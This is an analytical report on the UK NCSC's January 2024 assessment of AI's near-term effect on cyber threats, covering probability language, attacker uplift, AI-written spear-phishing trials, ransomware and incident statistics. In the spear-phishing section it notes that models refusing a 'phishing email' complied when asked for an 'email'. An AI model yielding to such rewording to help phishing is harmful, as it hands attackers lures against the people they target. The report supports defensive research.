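# The UK National Cyber Security Centre's January 2024 assessment of AI and the cyber threat

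## What the assessment said and what its probability words mean

*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* is a short intelligence assessment that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on 24 January 2024. The centre's analysts judged that artificial intelligence would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the following two years. They used similar phrases in most of their judgements, and each phrase stands for a probability range that British intelligence analysts have agreed on in advance.

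The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The government formed it in 2016 from parts of GCHQ, the security service MI5 and other bodies. It advises businesses, public bodies and individuals, and responds to attacks. Its assessment team, NCSC Assessment (NCSC-A), wrote the 2024 document. The team draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources, a mixture intelligence professionals call "all-source". The published text has no footnotes, so outside readers cannot tell which judgements rest on secret reporting and which on public research.

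The assessment came out less than three months after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where international leaders discussed the benefits and risks of AI models. The NCSC also published guidelines for developing AI systems securely that month. A government policy comment, printed above the analysts' own judgements, mentions the summit and describes how AI can help defenders, such as by detecting attacks and identifying malicious emails.

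### The stages of an attack

The judgements are written for readers who know something about how an attack unfolds. The NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper for organisations, describes a simple four-stage model: survey, delivery, breach and affect.

In the survey stage, the attacker looks for weaknesses using social media, public records and network scanning tools. The 2024 assessment calls this reconnaissance. In the delivery stage, the attacker gets into a position to exploit a weakness, for instance by sending an email with a malicious link or attachment. This is phishing, or spear-phishing if the attacker has chosen the recipient. Both are forms of social engineering, which means manipulating people into doing or revealing something useful. In the breach stage, the attacker exploits the weakness and gets a first foothold in an account or machine, known as initial access.

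"Affect" covers everything that follows. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account can install scanning tools and take over other systems on the same network (lateral movement), and copy data out (exfiltration). A criminal group may then run ransomware, which locks the victim's data until the victim pays. The group often also threatens to publish the data it has copied. Attackers may repeat these stages several times.

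The white paper also distinguishes commodity tools, which anyone can find online, from bespoke ones that an attacker builds for a particular purpose. Some bespoke tools exploit "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about. Once defenders discover a bespoke tool in use, it usually becomes a commodity, sometimes within days. In the 2024 assessment, "commoditisation" has a more commercial sense, in which skilled groups package their capability and sell it to others.

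### The key judgements

NCSC-A opened with eight key judgements. Four carry the phrase "almost certainly":

- AI would increase the volume and heighten the impact of attacks over the next two years, though unevenly.
- It would make reconnaissance and social engineering more effective, more efficient and harder to detect.
- It would make attacks on the UK more damaging, because attackers could analyse stolen data faster and use it to train AI models.
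- Towards 2025 and beyond, commoditisation would put better capability in the hands of both criminals and states.

The assessment's judgements about the limits of these gains were less certain. It said more sophisticated uses of AI were "highly likely" to be limited to attackers with good training data, expertise in both AI and cyber operations, and ample resources. More advanced uses were "unlikely" before 2025. It also said AI makes it easier for novice criminals, hackers-for-hire and hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause) to break into systems and gather information, which would "likely" contribute to the global ransomware threat over the next two years.

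The other two judgements have no probability phrase. One describes the present, when all types of attacker, state and non-state, skilled and less skilled, were already using AI to varying degrees. The other is a forecast that the threat to 2025 would come from improvements to existing techniques, and readers can't tell from the wording how confident the analysts were in it.

The assessment covers only how AI helps people attack computer systems. It excludes attacks on AI tools themselves and the risks an organisation takes on when it builds such tools into its own systems. NCSC-A expected defenders' use of AI to offset the effect on the threat, but wrote that more work was needed to establish by how much. It did not say whether the predicted rise in impact already accounts for that offset.

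The NCSC also assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", meaning an advanced system that transforms society. Its example was artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. It advised keeping the assumption under review but gave it no probability, so every judgement is conditional on it. If attackers gained access to such a breakthrough, the volume and impact of attacks would increase further, and the headline judgement would still hold. But the breakthrough could overturn the judgements about limits (advanced uses confined to a few attackers, and not before 2025).

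The forecasts also run to different dates. The judgements on overall volume and impact and on ransomware cover "the next two years", which ends in January 2026. Others run "to 2025", which could mean the start or end of that year. The judgement on advanced uses covers only the period "before 2025", little more than eleven months after publication. Another forecast, about moderate gains for less powerful states and for most of the companies that sell hacking capability to governments, covers "the next eighteen months", to July 2025.

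### The probability yardstick

The Ministry of Defence's intelligence staff devised a common scale for words like "likely" in the early 2000s, as Defence Intelligence (2023) recounts, and an updated form now serves the whole profession. Its keeper is the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post and team that the government created after Lord Butler's 2004 review of intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. PHIA sits in the Joint Intelligence Organisation and sets standards for more than 1,700 analysts across government, NCSC-A's among them. PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* (2023), which came out nine months before the NCSC's document, has these seven bands:

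| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | about 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | about 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | about 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

Defence Intelligence says the gaps between the bands are there to avoid giving a false impression of accuracy. They cover 30 of the scale's 100 points, including 50%. An analyst who believes the probability is 77% has to round up or down to a band.

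NCSC-A put the chance of a rise in the volume and impact of attacks at 95% or more. It put the chance that sophisticated uses would stay with well-resourced attackers at 80% to 90%, which leaves a 10% to 20% chance that they would spread further. The ransomware judgement is much weaker. "Likely" means 55% to 75%, which leaves a 25% to 45% chance that easier access through AI would not add to the ransomware threat.

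"Realistic possibility", which means a probability of 40% to just under 50%, appears only in the body of the text. The analysts used it, among other places, for the claim that highly capable states have enough malware to train an AI model to write new malware that evades current security filters. The claim is about what states already had in January 2024, and the analysts thought it slightly more likely to be false than true. The chance that a state would produce such malware this way must be lower, since a state with enough data would also have to train the model and get it to work.

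In the assessment, "unlikely" means a 25% to 35% chance that advanced uses would arrive before 2025. Applying that figure to the two-year period of the headline judgement would underestimate the risk. If the chance per month stayed constant, 25% to 35% over eleven months would grow to roughly 47% to 61% over twenty-four. This is only an illustration, and the monthly chance more plausibly rose because models were improving quickly.

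### Confidence and size

A probability can rest on a lot of evidence or very little, so British analysts also give a separate analytical confidence rating of high, moderate or low. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defines this as the soundness and stability of the basis for a probability judgement. Analysts weigh the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. Suppose one analyst writes "likely" after studying years of incident records and another writes it after reading three ambiguous reports. Both mean 55% to 75%, but the next report could easily move the second analyst to a different band.

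NCSC-A published no confidence ratings. PHIA's 2023 framework already called for a "robust Analytical Confidence Method", and the team may have used one in a version for officials. Readers outside government can see how likely each judgement is, but not how firm its basis is. This is a real loss because AI changes so fast that readers would want to know which judgements the analysts expected to revise. The United States has had problems with confidence levels too. A paper from the US National Intelligence University found that the country's agencies generally have not used them for their original purpose.

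"Almost certainly increase" would be correct whether the number of attacks rose by 2% or tenfold. Under the profession's common standards, which PHIA (2025) has also issued as a separate document, judgements should be falsifiable and include a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe, but they need not include a magnitude. NCSC-A graded the gains for different types of attacker on a scale from minimal to significant, but without numbers, and it gave no baseline count of attacks. It also said that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of operations "will indicate" that attackers have harnessed AI effectively. The headline judgement is therefore hard to prove wrong, because attacks can increase for many other reasons and any such increase would look like confirmation.

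### How readers understand the words

PHIA defends using words rather than figures by arguing that a number such as 55% would look too precise, since most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data. It also argues that a fixed vocabulary keeps analysts from writing "if x were to occur, then y might happen", which hints at a judgement without making one. NCSC-A did this when it wrote that a breakthrough in transformative AI "could have significant implications" for malware. PHIA also maintains that its ranges match an average reader's understanding of the terms.

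Data on that last point come from an online quiz by the mathematician and epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, who published the results in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. The quiz drew over 5,000 participants and more than 150,000 judgements. According to *CAPphrase*, Kucharski's page documenting the data, participants first compared pairs of phrases and then gave each of 19 phrases a number from 0 to 100%. The numbers for "realistic possibility" had the widest spread. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated figures for each phrase from the 5,174 sets of answers.

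In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) ran a similar test of the British terms with 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. The terms labelled links between people and an insurgent group on a chart, and the participants marked how probable each link was.

| Term | Official range | Quiz: median | Quiz: middle 80% of answers | Dutch group: median |
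|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% to <100% | 95% | 90% to 99% | 95% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% | 90% | 75% to 95% | 85% |
| Likely | 55% to 75% | 75% | 60% to 85% | 70% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to <50% | 60% | 25% to 80% | 60% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% | 20% | 5% to 30% | 30% |

PHIA's claim holds up well for the three strongest terms, which appear in most of the NCSC's key judgements, but it fails for "realistic possibility". The median reader in both groups took the phrase to mean a probability above 50%. That reader would conclude that capable states probably have enough malware to train a model, when NCSC-A thought it slightly more probable that they do not.

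The quiz has its limits. As Thimons points out, the participants were mostly native English speakers and highly educated, and they were judging phrases on their own. But the NCSC printed the yardstick above its key judgements, under the heading "How likely is a 'realistic possibility'?", so a careful reader could check what the terms meant. This may not have helped much, because Dhami and colleagues report from earlier research that attaching ranges to the terms has been largely ineffective, as people tend to keep their own sense of a word.

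Dhami and Mandel (2020), in *Words or numbers?*, conclude that intelligence agencies should reconsider their reliance on words. They grant that analysts find numbers harder to produce and that some readers handle them badly. But they think training can ease both problems, whereas the faults of verbal probabilities are inherent. The quiz supports PHIA's dislike of "might", since answers for "could happen", "may happen" and "might happen" were spread almost as widely as those for "realistic possibility". PHIA's worry about false precision is less persuasive, because a number can be a range. "A 40% to 50% chance" is exactly as imprecise as the yardstick, but readers could not take it to mean 80%.

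## Who gains what: reconnaissance, social engineering and less skilled attackers

The NCSC qualified its headline judgement by adding that AI's effect on the threat would be uneven. It estimated, in a table, the "uplift" that three classes of attacker would get in five activities over two years. The glossary does not define uplift, but the NCSC clearly uses it to mean the gain in an attacker's capability from using AI, whatever level the attacker started from.

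| Activity | Highly capable states | Capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime groups | Less skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Social engineering, including phishing and password theft | Uplift | Uplift | Significant (from low base) |
| Tools, meaning malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate (from low base) |
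| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC's grades, from lowest to highest, are minimal, moderate, plain "uplift" and significant, so "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift". The NCSC expected novices to gain more in reconnaissance than highly capable states would.

The qualification "from low base" matters because a large proportional gain can still be small in absolute terms. If AI raised the share of recipients fooled by a novice's phishing emails from 1% to 5%, and a skilled group's from 20% to 26%, the novice's success rate would grow fivefold and the group's by less than a third. But the group would gain more in absolute terms, six extra victims per hundred recipients against four, and would still fool about five times as many people. The NCSC did not say whether it was grading proportional or absolute gains, and "significant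 uplift" for novices is much easier to defend if the gains are proportional. It was worried about novices mainly because a lower barrier to entry would let more of them break into devices and accounts.

### Where the table and the text disagree

The table's row on tools conflicts with the written assessment. It lists moderate uplift in malware and exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for novices, but only minimal uplift for organised crime groups. According to paragraph 6, this work would continue to rely on human expertise, and any limited uplift was "highly likely" to be restricted to attackers who were already capable.

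The paragraph and the table would be consistent if the paragraph were about developing tools and the table about having them. In the table, the NCSC predicts that the middle group will pass AI-enabled tools on to novices, so a hacktivist could gain by buying malware that someone else had used AI to build. But the NCSC never drew that distinction. Or the NCSC may have expected chatbots to help novices write simple malware of a kind professionals could already write. That is plausible, but paragraph 6 rules out something close to it.

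The table's middle column has a smaller mismatch with the text. The text gives less powerful states and most commercial hacking companies "moderate" uplift in social engineering, reconnaissance and exfiltration over eighteen months. The table puts two of those three activities one grade higher, over two years. The extra six months might explain the difference, or the analysts may have used "moderate" loosely.

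The cell on states' tools, "realistic possibility of uplift", gives a likelihood of 40% to just under 50%, while the other cells give the size of the uplift. Readers therefore can't compare it with the "minimal uplift" beside it. A near-even chance of a large improvement in state malware could matter far more than a certain but tiny improvement in criminal malware, but the table doesn't show whether the analysts had a large improvement in mind.

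### How AI was expected to help

The NCSC expected AI to help attackers primarily with social engineering. Language models remove the translation, spelling and grammar mistakes that often give phishing away. They can also write lure documents, which are files designed to tempt a victim into opening them, and keep up a convincing exchange with a victim who replies. The NCSC said that people would struggle to tell whether an email or a password reset request was genuine, however well they understood cyber security.

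Before language models, attackers had to choose between sending many phishing messages and sending good ones. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an early study of phishing with GPT-4, describes mass phishing as easy to launch but often incoherent or badly written. Better attacks took time and required knowledge of the target, the target's native language and social engineering. A model that can research and write with little human effort makes it possible to produce good phishing messages in large numbers.

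Reconnaissance covers machines as well as people. When a software maker releases a security update, organisations have to install it before attackers exploit the flaw it fixes. The NCSC said the time available to do this was already shrinking. It judged that AI was "highly likely" to make the problem worse, because attackers would find vulnerable devices more quickly and precisely.

Less skilled attackers could use public AI models, which already largely spared them from building their own, especially for simple operations such as spear-phishing. They could also buy AI-enabled tools from more capable groups, which the NCSC thought were "almost certain" to sell to anyone willing to pay. Buyers do not need to know how to get good results from a model, so these sales could spread capability even if beginners found public models hard to use.

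### Why advanced uses were expected to stay with states

The NCSC's argument about the limits on attackers' use of AI rested mostly on training data. To write malware that evades security filters, a model would need to train on a large collection of good exploits and malware. Few attackers have such a collection, or the money and expertise to use it. The NCSC judged that highly capable states were "almost certainly" best placed to train such a model.

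The NCSC wrote that the barriers to scaling up automated reconnaissance, social engineering and malware were "all primarily related to data". It expected these barriers to weaken as attackers stole more data and trained better models on it, which would make later operations faster and more precise. It also saw a realistic possibility that data, expertise and money would matter less over time as better models spread.

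The argument is strongest if attackers have to train their own models. Someone who uses a general-purpose model benefits from the data and expertise its developer put into it. The NCSC accepted this for simple phishing but not for sophisticated attacks. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, still stressed expertise in 2026, when he tied the growing risk of large-scale exploitation to AI in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", as quoted in The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. His claim is about people who can use a model well, whether or not they own a special dataset.

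### Trials of AI-written spear-phishing

The best-known test from inside the forecast period supports the judgement on social engineering. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people around universities. The participants thought they had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups and recorded who clicked a link:

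| Email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI, with a human checking and correcting | 56% |

The AI tool searched the web for each person, wrote a profile, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write an email based on it. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. The researchers needed about 34 minutes per target to do the same work by hand, but it took under three minutes when a person only reviewed and corrected the AI's work. The fully automatic version needed no human time and cost about four cents an email. Most models refused to write a "phishing email", but asking for an "email" avoided the refusal.

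With about 25 people in a group, the matching 54% figures have a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way, so the AI could have been noticeably better or worse than the experts. The experts had also written a single email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. The gap between AI and the ordinary phishing email is much harder to explain by chance. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is a journal paper that reports the same click rates, so it is not a replication.

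*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in a far larger trial. The researchers sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training. They started with only email addresses and used small open models on their own hardware to research each person and write the message.

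| Email | Number sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a human | 100 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a human | 2,166 | 4.1% |

The human was a senior security researcher who spent five minutes researching each target and two minutes writing each email. The researcher got well over twice the AI's click rate, but needed nearly 12 hours for 100 emails. The AI, running on one graphics card, took about 45 seconds per email, at under three cents each. The researcher therefore got about two clicks an hour, while the AI got about eight, at roughly 30 cents a click. So a group with good writers gains mostly in volume. An attacker who would otherwise send a generic template also gains in quality, but still does much worse per email than the expert, which is a fair example of uplift from a low base.

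Czybik and colleagues say personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but their comparison overstates the effect. Everyone who received a personalised email had some public information online, while most people who received a generic one had none. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information, and these people clicked more often. Averaging their results gives a click rate of about 7% for the AI's generic email and 5% for the human's. Compared with those rates, AI personalisation raised clicks by a factor of about 1.5 to 2. This estimate is uncertain because each rate comes from only about 300 people.

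A real attacker may well do better. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by the research institute behind the trial, notes that the models were simple and that the staff had been trained previously and warned in advance. The warning may also help explain why the click rates were so far below those of Heiding and colleagues, whose participants were expecting marketing emails. Neither study's click rates can be generalised to all phishing.

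The trial also bears on the training-data argument, because data was a low barrier for phishing. The small models struggled to write well-structured emails, so the researchers used GPT-4o to generate fictitious people and matching phishing emails, then trained a small model further on those. They needed no stolen data. More information about the targets did not help much either. People with little or a moderate amount of public information clicked about 12% of the time, and those with the most only 6%. The researchers found that richer profiles led the models to paraphrase and drift off topic, though people with large public profiles may also be more careful. Neither trial tested whether data is a low barrier for malware.

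The university trial came out seven months after the forecast period ended in January 2026, but it used models that were public by early 2025. Attackers could therefore have run the same campaign within the period, though the trial cannot show how many did.

The evidence on detection is mixed. The university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers exposed it to their attacks. But they also considered human-written phishing emails hard to distinguish from legitimate ones, so this does not establish that AI made detection harder. In the earlier study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of 363 phishing emails when asked whether they were suspicious, with no false alarms. However, that test included only 18 legitimate emails, so it could easily have missed a false-alarm rate of one in ten, which would be intolerable in an office.

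### Can AI make a novice into a hacker?

Clicking on a link is only the start of most attacks, and the NCSC made the broader claim that AI lowered the barrier for novices to carry out "effective access and information gathering operations". Testing that properly requires a human uplift study. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, describes such studies as giving one group AI tools and a control group only basic internet access, then comparing their performance. It is increasingly hard to keep the control group from using AI, because search engines now include it and participants can use a chatbot at home. Both problems would tend to make the measured uplift too small.

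The evidence from hacking is thin. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one newcomer who used an AI tool in capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden strings of text. The study compared the newcomer with entrants to a national competition and found signs that AI helped them get oriented and progress faster. Because the study followed only one person and had no control group, it cannot separate the tool's effect from that person's talent. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) had 41 participants, mostly undergraduates studying computing. Twelve had no expertise in such contests and ten were novices, so its evidence about beginners comes from 22 people, most of whom may have known more about computers than the average opportunistic criminal.

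A controlled study in biology gives a better idea of what uplift from a low base can look like. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models more than tripled novices' accuracy, from about 5% to just over 17%, though they still got most answers wrong. Results varied widely between tasks. On one coding task the mean score rose from 0.167 to 0.778, and on many of the tests novices with AI came close to human experts or beat them. The coding result is suggestive because hacking involves a lot of code, but a benchmark score in biology is weak evidence about breaking into a defended network.

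*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, described by Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike. The attacker named the target and asked an AI agent (a model that can operate software and carry out a series of steps by itself) to find a way in, without telling it how to do the reconnaissance. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send its own commands to a database. Loui said that even older, freely available models can become powerful hacking tools with the right software around them. The instructions needed little skill, but the attacker may still have been skilled.

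### The rise in agent-assisted attacks after the forecast period

On 24 November 2026, ten months after its two-year forecast ended, the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, in which three officials described "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents. Attackers were running the agents through frameworks originally made for red teaming, which means authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences.

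These agents search everything a target has exposed to the internet and try one weakness after another. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the officials said the agents work faster than human attackers without such tools and learn instantly from failure. They are cheap to run because attackers combine the frameworks with inexpensive open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. According to Johnson, the results for victims ranged from outages to compromised systems.

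The officials also said that none of the weaknesses was new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen. The agents are easy to detect because they generate a lot of traffic, although Martin notes the NCSC's caution that later frameworks might be stealthier.

The size of the rise is less clear. As late as 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. On 3 November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found. Incident reports may have taken time to arrive. AI-assisted attacks could also rise sharply without changing the total much if attackers are switching from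 older methods.

The 2024 assessment predicted that AI would improve existing techniques and speed up the search for vulnerable devices, and the agents do both. But it also predicted that AI would help attackers most with social engineering, and the attacks the NCSC described in November 2026 work by finding and exploiting flaws in exposed systems, which doesn't require deceiving anyone. The attackers also got useful results from cheap, general-purpose models, without the specialised training data that the assessment had considered so important. However, these were not the sophisticated operations it expected states to dominate, and the officials said the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

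## Why better access was expected to mean more ransomware

Criminals who get into a network still have to make money from it, and many do so with ransomware. The NCSC expected AI to make ransomware worse by helping criminals break into more networks and do more harm with the data they stole.

The NCSC's argument had five parts:

1. AI "almost certainly" makes phishing and reconnaissance more effective.
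2. Phishing plays "an important role" in giving criminals the initial access they need for ransomware. The NCSC stated this as a fact.
3. Criminals who get in more easily will "likely" add to the global ransomware threat.
4. AI lets criminals analyse stolen data faster, which will "almost certainly" make attacks on the UK more harmful.
5. Defenders' use of AI will offset some of this. The NCSC gave neither a probability nor a size.

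The move from access to ransomware is the weakest, and the NCSC's own phrases show roughly how weak. It thought it almost certain, so at least 95% probable, that less skilled attackers would gain significantly in simple operations such as spear-phishing. It put the contribution to ransomware at 55% to 75%. If better access is the only way to get that contribution, then:

P(more ransomware) = P(better access) × P(more ransomware, given better access)

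The last term is therefore between 0.55 ÷ 1.00 and 0.75 ÷ 0.95, or about 55% to 79%. So if access improved, there was a 21% to 45% chance that ransomware would not increase as a result. Assuming a single route makes little difference here, because the chance that access would not improve was at most 5%. Allowing for other routes only lowers the bottom of the range to about 53%.

The NCSC's "likely" covers only the effect of better access on ransomware. It looks cautious, since a handful of extra attacks would count as a contribution. The NCSC was also at least 95% sure that faster analysis of stolen data would make attacks more harmful, and ransomware groups routinely steal data. Unless those groups somehow did not benefit, the chance that AI would worsen ransomware through at least one of these routes was well above 75%.

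The claim about phishing holds up reasonably well. *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (Constantin, 2026) reports the NCSC's finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: phishing, exploiting public-facing applications, misusing valid accounts or exploiting remote services. But attackers could switch from the other three methods to phishing as phishing gets easier, in which case the number of break-ins might not rise.

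### Does access limit the ransomware business?

In *Beyond the Hype* (2026), a commentary for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl dispute the link between access and ransomware. They argue that criminals already have an effectively unlimited supply of potential victims because so many organisations are poorly defended. When the Cl0p group exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, it compromised data relating to more than a thousand victims at once, and there were signs that it then struggled to manage them all.

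Lyne and MacColl also point to the history of ransomware, which took off in the late 2010s using techniques that banking malware had relied on for nearly a decade. The important changes were commercial, as criminals moved from individuals to organisations that could afford larger ransoms, specialised in different parts of an attack, and took payment in cryptocurrency. On this view, most criminals keep using methods that work, and adopt new technology only when it raises profits or when old methods stop paying.

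This is a serious objection for established groups. A group that has access to 50 networks but can handle only ten victims a month will not attack more if AI gives it access to 100. It could choose the ten richest victims, but that would increase the harm per attack, not the number of attacks.

That argument is less convincing for novices, who were the NCSC's main concern. An unskilled person may be short of victims even if the industry as a whole is not, and a beginner who can now get in may be able to buy the rest of what an attack needs. In its August 2025 threat intelligence report, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a criminal who seemed unable to write working malware alone but had used Claude to develop ransomware and was selling it for $400 to $1,200. This is direct evidence that AI-assisted ransomware was for sale, though the report could not show how many attacks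 resulted.

Cl0p's trouble also seems to have been a shortage of labour. If AI can read stolen files and draft messages to victims, a group can handle more victims, and access starts to matter again. The objection is therefore strongest while AI improves break-ins faster than it improves the work that follows. MOVEit is a single case, so I would not base a general claim about the industry on it, but it helps explain why "likely" was a more sensible choice than "almost certain".

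### What criminals do with stolen data

The case for greater harm starts from a weakness in how ransomware groups work. In The Record's *Ransomware attacks hit record level in UK, according to neglected official data*, published in September 2023, MacColl said that lawyers and forensic experts often needed weeks or months to work out what criminals had taken. The criminals faced the same task, and he doubted that, much of the time, they knew what they had. Extorting individuals over their records would bring in "several dollars at most" per person, too little to justify cleaning and organising the data.

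RUSI describes groups that copy whole databases with automated scripts but lack the staff, knowledge and English to review them. A language model can search such a collection for trade secrets, insurance documents or embarrassing emails, which give the criminals more leverage over the victim. The NCSC also expected AI to help earlier in the attack, by identifying valuable files to copy. It rated this "highly likely", one band below the likelihood it gave to its key judgement on the harm from faster analysis.

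There are now some actual cases. Lyne and MacColl cite a GuidePoint Security report that the FulcrumSec group used a language model to find leverage in stolen data while negotiating with a victim. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Instead of encrypting the data, the criminal threatened to publish it. Claude analysed the victims' financial records to help set the ransoms, some of which exceeded $500,000, and wrote the ransom notes.

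These cases confirm the mechanism but don't show that it is common, and Anthropic can only see misuse of its own models. RUSI found limited evidence of widespread adoption, and most of the use it describes is mundane. Leaked chats from the BlackBasta group show members talking about using ChatGPT to phish, debug tools and check stolen email addresses. A human still chose the targets and oversaw every stage of the JADEPUFFER operation, which some reports presented as ransomware run by an AI agent.

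Old stolen data could also become more valuable. When the National Crime Agency disrupted the LockBit group in 2024, it found that LockBit had never deleted stolen data, even for victims who paid. In March 2026 a criminal marketplace called Leak Bazaar opened to sell data from ransomware attacks. If AI makes stolen files easy to sort, criminals could make money from years of them without new break-ins. The NCSC had also predicted that attackers would train AI models on what they stole, but RUSI's examples all involve criminals reading or selling data.

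### How much defence offsets

The NCSC's later statements differ on how far AI helps defenders. Martin reports that the 2026 annual review says the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders own or run the systems under attack, so they can monitor and change them and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. But the NCSC called this advantage "not a given", because it depends on clear direction, investment and disciplined adoption.

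Martin reports that David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that AI would probably benefit attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on.

The annual review and Chismon's warning can both be right, because the review is about what defenders could do with control of their own systems and the warning is about what most can do now. The Linux kernel project, for example, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026 alone, but a fix protects only the organisations that install it. The NCSC says that even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws their victims had not patched in time. An attacker can use a new tool the same day, while a hospital may have to find money, staff and a quiet weekend before it can update a server.

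The largest British AI defence schemes also came too late to affect the 2024 forecast. The government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents that it previewed in July 2026. It plans to spend another £70 million on a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. An AI pilot called DROMOS has found hundreds of potential security issues in government systems, some of them critical, which now need fixing. If autonomous defence was still immature in late 2026, it probably offset little of the threat in 2024 and 2025, although attackers also had weaker tools then.

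### Did volume and impact rise?

The headline judgement covered the volume and impact of attacks from January 2024 to January 2026. The NCSC counts incidents from September to August, so 2024–25 is its only full reporting year in that period. The figures for 2023–24 come from the NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024), and the later ones come from Infosecurity Magazine (2025) and Constantin.

Allnutt (2024), in *Ransomware and the ICO*, gives the number of ransomware attacks that organisations reported to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. The government's survey of businesses is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'* compares the survey's ransomware results with earlier years, and Computer Weekly does the same for all breaches. The payment figures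 are from Eastern Eye's *Businesses paying ransom to cyber attackers jump to 24 per cent*.

| Measure | Figures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Volume** | | |
| Reports of attacks to the NCSC | 1,957 (2023–24), 1,727 (2024–25), 1,831 (2025–26) | Attacks that victims keep quiet |
| Incidents needing NCSC support | 371 (2022–23), 430 (2023–24), 429 (2024–25), 337 (2025–26) | Most smaller attacks |
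| Ransomware reports to the ICO | 1,253 (2023), at most about 480 (first half of 2024, estimated) | Attacks that expose no personal data, and everything since mid-2024 |
| Businesses with any breach or attack | 50% (2023/24), about 43% (2024/25), 43% (2025/26) | Repeat attacks on the same business |
| Businesses hit by ransomware | 3% (2023/24), 3% (2024/25), 1% (2025/26) | Victims who won't admit it, and all of 2026 |
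| **Impact** | | |
| Nationally significant incidents | 89 (2023–24), 204 (2024–25), 80 (2025–26) | Harm spread over many small victims |
| Businesses paying a ransom | 14.4% (2024), 24.3% (2025) | The number of victims and the total paid |

The volume of incidents did not clearly rise. Reports to the NCSC fell by 12% between 2023–24 and 2024–25. The number of incidents needing its support barely changed over the same period, although it remained 16% higher than in 2022–23.

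The number of ransomware reports to the ICO in 2024 can be estimated from published counts. Allnutt gives a total of 3,760 from the start of 2019 to mid-2024, and yearly counts for 2019, 2021 and 2023. The Record gives 440 for 2020 and 706 for 2022. Subtracting these five years from the total leaves about 480 for the first half of 2024, or fewer if the ICO later raised the 2020 and 2022 counts, as it did for 2019 and 2021. At that pace, 2024 would have ended with fewer than 1,000 reports, well below 2023. The big jump in reports therefore came before the forecast period began.

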